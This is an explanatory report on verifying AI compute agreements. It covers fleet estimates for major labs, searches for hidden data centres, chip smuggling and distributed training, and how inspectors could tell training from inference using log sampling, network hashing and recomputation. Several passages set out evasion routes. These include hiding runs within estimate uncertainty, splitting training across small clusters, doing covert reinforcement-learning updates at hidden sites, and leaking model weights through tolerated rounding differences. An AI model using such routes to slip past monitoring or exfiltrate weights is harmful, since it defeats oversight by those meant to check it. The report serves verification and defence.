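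AI labs often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so an analyst has to add the capacity they have contracted from cloud companies. Sometimes the supplier discloses the details before the lab does. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, told investors in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in its Colossus data centres, and that either side could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison 2026). An analyst who adds this capacity to Anthropic's total must subtract it from SpaceX's to avoid counting the same chips twice.

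Anthropic's own prospectus followed in October. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's deals with SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, and that compute cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. When both sides of a contract report to investors, a lab that wants to hide rented capacity needs its supplier to hide it too, and both would risk prosecution for misleading investors. That risk doesn't arise when a privately held lab rents from a privately held cloud provider.

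An analyst estimating what a lab can run this year needs the payment schedule for its contracts, because their headline value can mislead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes an amended filing with $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Only $70.7 billion of that total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

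### Converting money into chips

If a lab rents chips around the clock, the size of its fleet follows from its spending:

H100-equivalents = yearly spending ÷ (price per hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this method to estimate Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2024. The press had reported cloud bills of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025, which suggests an annual spending rate of about $3.58 billion at that point. At $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that pays for 209,000 of them.

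OpenAI's computing power can be estimated in two independent ways. The company has disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents based on the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Agreement between the two methods offers some reassurance about honest errors but less about deception, since a lab that hid a data centre could leave it out of both its disclosed capacity and its reported spending.

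The conversion into H100-equivalents compares how many 8-bit operations (a low-precision form of arithmetic) each chip can theoretically perform per second. By this measure, a Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100.

The next step is to subtract chips with known uses outside frontier AI, which matters most for labs inside larger companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs some of Google's own models for companies. Google DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendations. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its chips for frontier AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements.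 These proportions are rough, and a parent company can change them without buying more chips.

Finally, the analyst has to work out how uncertainty in the inputs affects the estimate. Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each input a range, draws a random value from each range, calculates the fleet's size and repeats this many times. It reports the median result as its central estimate, with a range that contains 90% of the results.

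The first three columns below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and describe December 2025, in H100-equivalents. The fourth is the top of the range minus the central estimate. The fifth is how long that many chips would take to complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the size assumed in the previous section's deadlines.

| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range | Possible excess | Time for the run |
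|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 442,000 | 20 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 966,000 | 9 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 527,000 | 16 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 642,000 | 14 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 85,000 | 102 days |

If an agreement had capped each lab at its central estimate, OpenAI could have exceeded its cap by 442,000 chips without clearly contradicting the public evidence. Those chips alone could have finished the run in under three weeks. SpaceXAI's range is much narrower because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres. All five ranges reflect ordinary uncertainty, such as not knowing what a lab pays for its chips, but they don't account for a lab deliberately misleading the analyst.

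The figures also arrive late. Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026, more than eight months after the date they describe. It found that OpenAI's fleet had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years. At that rate, OpenAI would have added 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first two weeks of 2026. Chip sales can give earlier warning. Nvidia reports every quarter, and Epoch AI assumes that chips come into use between half a quarter and two quarters after the sale, so an unusually large order may appear in Nvidia's accounts before the buyer can use the chips.

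### A large build-up and a single run

A cloud contract worth $10 billion a year pays for about 571,000 H100-equivalents if each rents for $2 an hour, and about 285,000 at $4. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and Epoch AI reports that prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If the price rose from $2 to $2.60, the same contract would pay for about 439,000.

Individual contracts can differ widely from such averages. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If it rented only Colossus 1, it would pay up to $5.71 per H100-equivalent per hour. The true price must be lower, but the size of its share of Colossus 2 isn't public, so $5.71 is only an upper limit.

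A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 7,900 H100-years at 40% of peak speed. That is 1.4% of what the $10 billion fleet could do in a year if chips cost $2 an hour, and 2.8% if they cost $4. Over 90 days, the run would occupy about 32,000 chips, or between 6% and 11% of the fleet. Uncertainty about the price alone can change the estimated fleet size by a factor of two, which is more than enough to hide the run. The lab's bill might not change at all, since it could use chips it already rented.

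A large build-up is much easier to see. Anthropic's compute cost ran at $22.4 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, and its obligations for the 12 months after September are more than three times that. Some of the money will pay for equipment and buildings that last for years, so the fleet may not grow in proportion, but growth on this scale would stand out at any plausible price of compute. Fleet totals can therefore help to enforce a cap on chips if the cap leaves a wide enough margin, but they can't show whether a lab has done one forbidden run.

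### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

A public dispute in early 2025 arose from confusing the cost of one training run with the cost of a lab's whole fleet of chips. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made to satisfy US export rules. At an assumed $2 an hour, this came to $5.6 million. After DeepSeek released a stronger model, R1, in January, many commentators treated that figure as the full cost of catching up with American labs. SemiAnalysis responded that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, with servers worth more than $1 billion.

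The two figures do not conflict. DeepSeek's figure covered the final training of one model, which works out to about 57 days on 2,048 chips, and the company said this excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips that the lab and the fund could use for research, training, serving customers and financial trading. If all 50,000 chips had been as fast as an H800, they could have completed DeepSeek's training run in 56 hours.

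SemiAnalysis thought that about 30,000 of the chips were H20s, a later and much weaker export model with roughly 15% of an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The fleet would therefore be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, half the number in the headlines. The V3 run, at about 318 chip-years, would still have used only 1.3% of such a fleet's annual capacity.

Outsiders could check the smaller figure because DeepSeek had published the model and details of its training. The model used 37 billion of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token (a piece of text), and it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). The reported chip-hours would supply about 4 × 10^24 at 40% of peak speed, so the claim was believable. Labs that keep their models closed do not usually publish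 enough for this check.

The larger figure was harder to test. Analysts cited by Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia shipped around a million H20s in 2024, so 30,000 would have been only about 3% of them. Sales data can show that China had enough chips for the estimate to be possible, but not that DeepSeek had them. SemiAnalysis also included about 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China, so an analyst working from official sales would have attributed them to another buyer. A cap on the FLOP of a single run would have applied to the first number and a cap on chips to the second, so checking DeepSeek's claim about one would have revealed nothing about the other.

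### Resellers, smugglers and shared clouds

Smuggled chips are still counted in the world total because Nvidia has recorded their sale, but they are attributed to the wrong owner. Epoch AI does not explicitly model smuggling into China. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. A range that wide would make it very hard to enforce a tight cap on a Chinese lab using sales data alone.

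An American lab can legally buy or rent chips through a reseller, a subsidiary or a small cloud that publishes no accounts, so it doesn't need smugglers. Nvidia's sales to buyers outside the hyperscalers were $47.5 billion in one quarter. If 1% of that went to a secret project, no published figure would look odd. With 80% of the money spent on chips at $40,000 each, the project would get 9,500 chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months.

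Shared clouds cause a different problem, because a provider can move chips from one customer to another within hours. Epoch AI has to decide whether chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models count as OpenAI's, and notes that they could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may have no power to redirect them to research, which is a good reason to leave them out. But an agreement would need a written rule on whether to count such chips, or two honest monitors could report totals that differ by up to a quarter.

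Chip sales also overstate the computing power in use, because chips take time to install. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, but only 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. The central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million. With a one-quarter delay, that leaves about 10 million running for other users and 4 million waiting to be installed. A secret fleet of 100,000 would be less than 1% of either the running or the sold total.

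Some of a lab's rivals have better information than any analyst because they supply its computing power. Google and SpaceX both rent chips to Anthropic and compete with it. Forlini notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists this as a business risk, since its cloud suppliers may learn about its computing needs and use this against it. The same access is useful for verification because a supplier has exact records of the capacity it provides. However, confidentiality terms and competition law may stop it from sharing them, and it sees only part of the lab's total. Cloud suppliers' records may also come to cover less of Anthropic's computing power. Since September 2026 Anthropic has been arranging its own data centres through partners, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and Google and Amazon may not know how much capacity those partners supply.

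### Research, training and serving customers

Monitors who know how many chips a lab has must still estimate how many it could use for a forbidden project. A lab with many users can't use all its chips for training without cutting those users off. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and serving customers in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI also concludes that research and training made up most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

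Company accounts can help with these estimates because accountants usually record the cost of serving paying customers separately from research. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked audited accounts in which OpenAI's costs totaled $34 billion in 2025. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, as did about 81% of the cost of revenue, which is what it costs to deliver the product. But payments to Microsoft have also included a share of OpenAI's revenue, so they aren't a direct measure of spending on chips. Companies also have some choice about where to record the cost of free users.

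A small error in the estimated split between serving customers and research can hide a lot of computing power. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If 45% of the fleet served customers instead of 50%, another 87,000 were available for research, enough for eleven runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. The large share that goes to experiments also makes cheating harder to detect, because a heavy and irregular research load is normal.

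Even an exact split would not separate permitted work from forbidden work. A lab that uses its own models for research is also running inference, which its accounts might record as research or as an office expense. A limit on automated AI research could restrict this use, but a lab could increase it without changing the size of its fleet by giving its own staff chips that had been serving customers.

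## Searching for undeclared data centres

Estimates of how many chips a rival has are too rough to rule out a secret fleet of 100,000 or more. But those chips would need a building, electricity, cooling and people to repair them, and outsiders might notice any of these. The chance of detection depends mostly on the size of the site.

### How large a hidden site would be

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts of power. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart work, has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents could go uncounted under MIRI's draft treaty.

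The table shows how much power hidden fleets of various sizes would draw, and how long they would take to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the three smallest sites would look from outside. The other two comparisons use Epoch AI's figures for known data centres.

| Hidden fleet, in H100-equivalents | Power | Time for the run | Appearance or comparison |
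|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 8 years | A building with chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 290 days | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | Half the computing power of Google's Omaha site |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 6 days | Nearly the power use of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio |

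A fleet of 500,000 could finish the run in less than a week, too quickly for anyone to respond, so rivals would have to find the site while the lab was still building it. They might well have time, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for large sites to reach a gigawatt. A fleet of 10,000 would have to run for more than nine months, but it could fit into an existing building, so there might be no construction to notice.

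Newer chips also reduce the power a hidden site needs. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site's computing equipment uses 237 MW for 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 MW for 904,000 in the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At that efficiency, with another 30% for cooling and other overheads, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 6 MW, and searches of satellite images seem to stop working somewhere below 10 MW.

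### Cooling and heat

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs so much cooling equipment that some of it has to stand outside or on the roof. Epoch AI identifies and measures this equipment in satellite images and converts the result into megawatts. The images are commercially available, so a lab or an auditor could do the same without the rival's consent.

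Koopmanschap and Barten explain why this works for large sites and fails for small ones. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it is usually cooled by cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a building this small looks odd. Facilities with 1,000 H100-equivalents tend to use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on supermarkets and offices.

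The only detection rate they report fits this pattern. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). The test was small and included no deliberately disguised sites. A real search would also produce false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads, and someone would have to check each one.

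Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. The satellite company SatVu told Payload, a space-industry publication, that its images show when a data centre turns on its cooling or a substation starts to give off heat. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes using thermal drones to confirm that two units at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, were operating. Both companies sell this information, so a lab could buy it, but they were describing known sites. Drones also need access to the airspace, which a hostile government could refuse.

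Heat doesn't show what the chips are doing, either. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* covers a SatVu image of a 700 MW cryptocurrency mine in Texas. Judging by heat alone, an observer could mistake the mine for an AI data centre large enough to hold the biggest fleet in the table.

### Electricity, permits and suppliers

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data centre's demand stays high around the clock. A utility could search its customers' records for that constant high demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for investigators to check one by one, but investigators would also have to rule out smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. If the search threshold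 were lowered to 100 kW, it would include millions of ordinary businesses.

A rival lab has no right to see a utility's customer records. A shared auditor could ask each lab for permission to see its accounts, but a secret site would probably have an account in another name. Only a government could make a utility search all its customers' records. Companies can still read regulatory filings, which sometimes mention large new grid connections. Epoch AI uses such filings for its Omaha estimate.

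Generating power on site would keep a data centre out of the utility's records, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly easy at any scale. But on-site generation at a large data centre creates other evidence. According to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI used permits for natural-gas turbines, land-use maps and images of cooling equipment to estimate the size of Meta's Prometheus site at 691 MW.

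A company can also cheaply search building permits in places that publish them. But SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting* points out that developers file permits for projects they never start. A lab that moved chips into an existing factory might not need a permit that mentioned computing, and a permit may name only a contractor or a subsidiary.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring who buys the equipment needed to build and run data centres. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining data on these purchases with other open sources, much as banks combine scattered information for anti-money-laundering (AML) checks. It mentions that SemiAnalysis already sells an expensive model of the world's AI data centres. A wealthy lab could afford the model but could not see a supplier's private order book. Chillers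 and transformers are also used in many other kinds of buildings, so an order for them is only a reason to look more closely.

Finally, investigators could compare the number of chips made with the number that labs declare. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit may be reasonable for a secret buyer, but it doesn't hold for a well-known lab that cheats, because a company can keep chips it is known to own in a building nobody has found. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites accounts for only 15% of the chips.

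### How accurately outsiders measure known sites

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds data centres through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, then studies each site using images, permits and company disclosures. Construction progress is fairly easy to judge. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* reported earthworks and early structural work at OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico in June 2026. The site had no finished roofs or signs of active cooling, so Epoch AI put its computing power at zero.

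Measuring the capacity of a site in operation is harder. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's researchers warned that capacity estimates can vary by up to a factor of two with the speed of the cooling fans. If the Omaha site had twice its estimated capacity, it would have room for another 199,000 H100-equivalents. Other evidence can narrow the range, but large errors still happen, as with Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

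A lab could therefore keep undeclared chips inside a declared data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists possibilities including chips in ordinary server rooms that the owner leaves out of its report, chips in areas that supposedly contain none, and chips that staff move during an inspection. A search for unknown buildings would not find these chips, so an inspector would have to enter the site and count them.

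Few other error rates have been published. The Federation of American Scientists tried satellite tracking on xAI's Colossus and a Khazna data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* noted that the method had no public baseline assessment. SynMax buys weekly images of 886 campuses, but it has no authoritative record to check its forecasts against, because US data centres have no official monthly reporting like that for power plants.

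Nobody seems to have published a tested estimate of how likely outsiders are to find a covert AI site, or how long they would take. In a fair test, the searchers would not know where the sites were. For instance, a utility could give a team only satellite images of its region, then compare the team's findings with its own list of large customers.

Early IAEA nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), although other countries discovered the secret weapons programmes, or the governments running them gave them up, before any produced a weapon. Inspectors could have less time to find a hidden data centre, because building a bomb in secret takes years, while a lab with 100,000 hidden chips could finish a large training run in a month.

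### Disguised and underwater sites

If a lab or government expects others to search, it can choose a site that doesn't look like a data centre. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a fleet of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many common failures require someone to reconnect a part or clean an optical fibre by hand.

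Teague and colleagues think that heat from running capsules would be hard to detect except in shallow, calm water, and that underwater microphones would work only slightly better. Construction would be more visible. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, which takes skills similar to those needed to build the capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Most commercial ships broadcast their positions, so a company could follow them too.

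Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely choose an underground site or a building disguised as ordinary industry. Such a site would have the same failures and need technicians around the clock, any of whom might tip off an outsider. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000.

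### How many chips could go missing

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence, if it began a competent effort a year before an agreement between the two countries. This 80% interval, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that the US also acts competently. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not adjusted for the chance that the project would be discovered later.

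That is three times the top of the MIRI researcher's range, partly because the scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents will exist by the start of 2029. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the group's estimate as a percentage, saying that 98.5% of existing chips could be tracked down. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and the missing 1.5% of those would be 300,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days.

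The group is less worried about this than one might expect. It calculates that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This estimate assumes that better training methods don't reach the hidden project, and one commenter asked what would stop the project's researchers from rediscovering methods that the agreement had banned. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

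Chip smuggling despite US export controls provides some real-world evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, public investigations have uncovered less than half. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily in secret buildings, and fewer would probably go missing under an agreement with inspectors. Still, the median already exceeds the MIRI researcher's upper guess, so that guess looks rather optimistic unless tracking improves a great deal.

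### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable because covert buildings may be hard to find, whereas only a few companies make advanced chips. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all the processors, and three companies make the fast memory those processors use. If these companies cooperated, monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

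After that, the simplest way to keep track of chips is to send inspectors to count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. A shared auditor could do this with existing technology for labs that gave it access. It would confirm that the declared chips were still there, but it wouldn't find chips a lab had never declared.

Each chip could instead prove its location remotely. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. The method needs new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one, and it fails if someone extracts the key.

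Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in the check possibly revealing only a chip's general location, since governments would not want to expose their exact sites. For an agreement among American labs, this is a weakness, because a check accurate to a few hundred kilometres could show that a chip had gone abroad but could not distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the next town.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree that the narrow supply chain makes new chips easier to control, but they worry about the millions of chips sold before any agreement begins. Unless monitors can find those chips, they will see only what each party chooses to show, so Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden capacity will decide whether verification succeeds. They don't conclude that most research should go into this search, because progress may be easier on other problems. Baker and colleagues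 also treat hidden sites as a separate problem, but would rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They describe satellite images as a less robust supplement.

For labs, tracking seems the better choice for future chips, but it depends on companies outside the agreement. A lab can't order Nvidia to reveal where its rivals' chips went. None of the controls in the White House accord involves tracking chips. Until suppliers agree to help or a government compels them, labs will have to rely on sales estimates and searches for large buildings.

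### Training spread over many small sites

In distributed training, several sites train the same model, each on its own part of the data, and regularly exchange updates. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. At MIRI's power figure, each cluster would draw 6.5 MW, below the level at which the satellite classifier worked. Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 chips and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days if they lost no computing power to slow connections, though in practice they would lose some.

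A lab could split its chips among small sites, which would make each building harder to recognise. It would still need at least as many chips in total, which strengthens the case for tracking chips.

MIRI's proposed treaty had such a loophole, because someone could combine many clusters that each fell below its limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored sites. The treaty banned networks of such clusters, but inspectors who found one cluster could not easily prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also limiting a cluster's fast memory to 1,280 gigabytes. According to MIRI, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many clusters. Technicians would then have to visit tens of thousands of clusters, so MIRI thinks the operation would be highly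 unlikely to stay secret.

The figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales, and MIRI had not yet released the full research when it announced them. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the new memory limit doesn't reduce the number of H100s allowed in a cluster. It affects only chips that have more memory relative to their speed than H100s do.

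Some serious breaches would need far fewer than tens of thousands of clusters. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one year on about 500 clusters of 16 H100s, or 2,500 clusters a fifth that size. The treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which five full-sized clusters or 25 smaller ones could reach in a year. Even if distance between the clusters wasted half their computing power, 10 full-sized clusters or 50 smaller ones would be enough. Each full-sized cluster would draw about 21 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image or a utility's records, and a handful of trusted technicians could probably look after all of them. MIRI's argument about secrecy is therefore much stronger for a frontier-scale run than for the smallest run its treaty forbids.

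MIRI's other defences don't depend on recognising a building from outside. It expects governments to locate a very large percentage of existing chips when the treaty begins, which would leave few for a secret network, but the smuggling estimates cast doubt on whether governments could find that many. MIRI also counts on rewards for whistleblowers and on challenge inspections, in which the United States or China could demand access to a suspected site. Inspectors who found one cluster might trace its internet traffic to the others, though MIRI accepts that a cheat could make this difficult.

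An agreement among labs would probably not have a 16-chip limit, since the labs would still need large fleets to serve their customers. A lab could split a forbidden run across several cloud companies, renting a few thousand chips from each in data centres that are already known. Each company would know how many chips it had rented out, but only someone with all the companies' records and the real identity of each customer could add up the lab's total.

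## Checking what known chips are being used for

A lab can cheat in a data centre that everyone knows about by training a forbidden model there and claiming that the chips are serving customers. An inspector then has to tell training from inference without relying on the lab's word. The known ways of doing this all require access to the chips, their cables or their records, so a rival lab can't use them by itself. A shared auditor could use them with the lab's consent, a cloud company could use some of them on its own tenants, and a government could require them.

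### How training differs from inference

To answer a question, chips run the input forward through the model's parameters and produce the next piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error (together, these changes are called the gradient), and an update that applies the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

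Training and serving customers differ most clearly in their network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the data and then pool their gradients, typically about once a second. A gradient can fill many gigabytes, whereas a model serving customers mostly receives and sends text. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer estimates from Google's usage that a server rack with the power of 100 H100s takes in about 20 kilobytes of text a second. The fast cables between racks can carry about 400 gigabytes a second.

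Training and serving also differ in how they use memory and storage. Serving a finished model typically takes about two bytes of memory per parameter, plus space for the conversations in progress. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also stores the gradient and a record of past updates. Training also changes the parameters, which serving does not, and labs regularly save copies, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a failure. One copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes.

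Reinforcement learning narrows all these differences. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which is inference. Clymer worries that a lab could generate them on its declared chips and do the updates at a hidden site with perhaps 5% of its computing power. The declared chips would then never run a backward pass, so testing them for one would reveal nothing. The lab would still have to move each new version of the model onto the declared chips and the attempts off them, so checks on traffic and memory could catch it.

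### Rerunning a random sample of jobs

Inspectors could require a lab to log every job its chips run, then check a random sample by having those jobs rerun. The lab first declares which model and software it is using. A tap on the network cable copies the traffic and reduces each stretch of it to a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The inspectors keep the hashes and the lab keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the lab supplies the matching inputs and outputs to a sealed computer, which reruns the declared model on the inputs and compares the results with the outputs. The lab can't rewrite its log, because altered data wouldn't match the hashes.

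If a cheat has falsified a share f of the logged jobs, each random rerun has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest one. The chance that k reruns catch at least one false job is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a lab falsifies 1% of the log (f = 1%) and inspectors rerun 300 jobs (k = 300), the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This is nearly the same whether the log contains a million jobs or a billion. But if the lab falsifies only 0.1% of the log, 300 reruns have a 26% chance of catching it. Inspectors who reran 300 jobs a day would then need ten days to reach 95%. If the lab falsified only 0.01%, they would need 100 days, and a large training run could be over by then.

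The formula also treats all jobs as equal, although one false entry could cover a month of training. Inspectors should therefore select jobs in proportion to their logged chip-hours.

Sampling the log can't detect forbidden work that the lab never logs. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 90,000 of them to serve customers, logging every one of those jobs truthfully. It uses the other 10,000 to train a forbidden model and logs none of that work. Then f is zero, and so is the chance of detection for any k, even if inspectors rerun every job in the log.

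To close this gap, inspectors must show that the logged jobs account for nearly everything the chips could have done. Clymer calls this proof of work, or proof of memory if the inspectors account for memory instead. They measure how many chip-hours the sampled jobs take to rerun, scale that up to the whole log, and compare it with the data centre's capacity. In the example, the logged jobs would account for 2.16 million of the 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. The lab might say the other 240,000 were idle because its customers were asleep, and at honest labs this is often true. An agreement would probably have to require labs to switch off idle chips or run a filler task on them that inspectors can check.

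Clymer wants this accounting to cover more than 95% of the computing, because a lab that cheats may have 5% hidden elsewhere anyway. That margin seems too generous for the largest labs, since 5% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics, because passive optical splitters would give the lab its own copy of whatever goes to the inspectors, so the lab could confirm that they receive only hashes. The gateway would also rewrite the parts of network traffic, such as timing, in which someone could hide a message. Both sides would still have to trust that no other cable leaves the building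 and that nobody carries data out by hand. Even then, the gateway would stop a lab from removing the results of forbidden work, but not from doing the work. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The paper presents a design and reports no tests of a working device.

Recomputation has been developed further, though reruns don't always match exactly because the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can hide data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how much data could be hidden this way on four open models, to help stop thieves from smuggling out a model inside its answers. For one of them, when the test wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest output, less than 0.5% of the information in the output could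 be smuggled data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

A test that inspectors repeat often enough will eventually raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a version they can apply after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. Some very slow leaks went undetected for at least 250 responses. Clymer thinks the leak must fall below 0.01% to stop covert reinforcement learning, which is one-fiftieth of the 0.5% limit in the earlier test. That may be stricter than necessary, because an experiment he cites found that learning already begins to suffer when a lab keeps only one attempt in sixteen.

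Rerunning jobs also requires the model's parameters. A lab is unlikely to give these to a rival, so the sealed computer would have to belong to an auditor both labs accept, or sit inside the lab's own data centre under joint guard.

### Slowing the network

Inspectors could also make training impractical by replacing the fast cables it needs between racks with ordinary ones that carry about 100 megabytes a second. For a stricter limit, they could fit taps to verify that each rack sends and receives no more than 100 kilobytes a second. That is still five times the rate at which Clymer estimates a Google rack takes in text.

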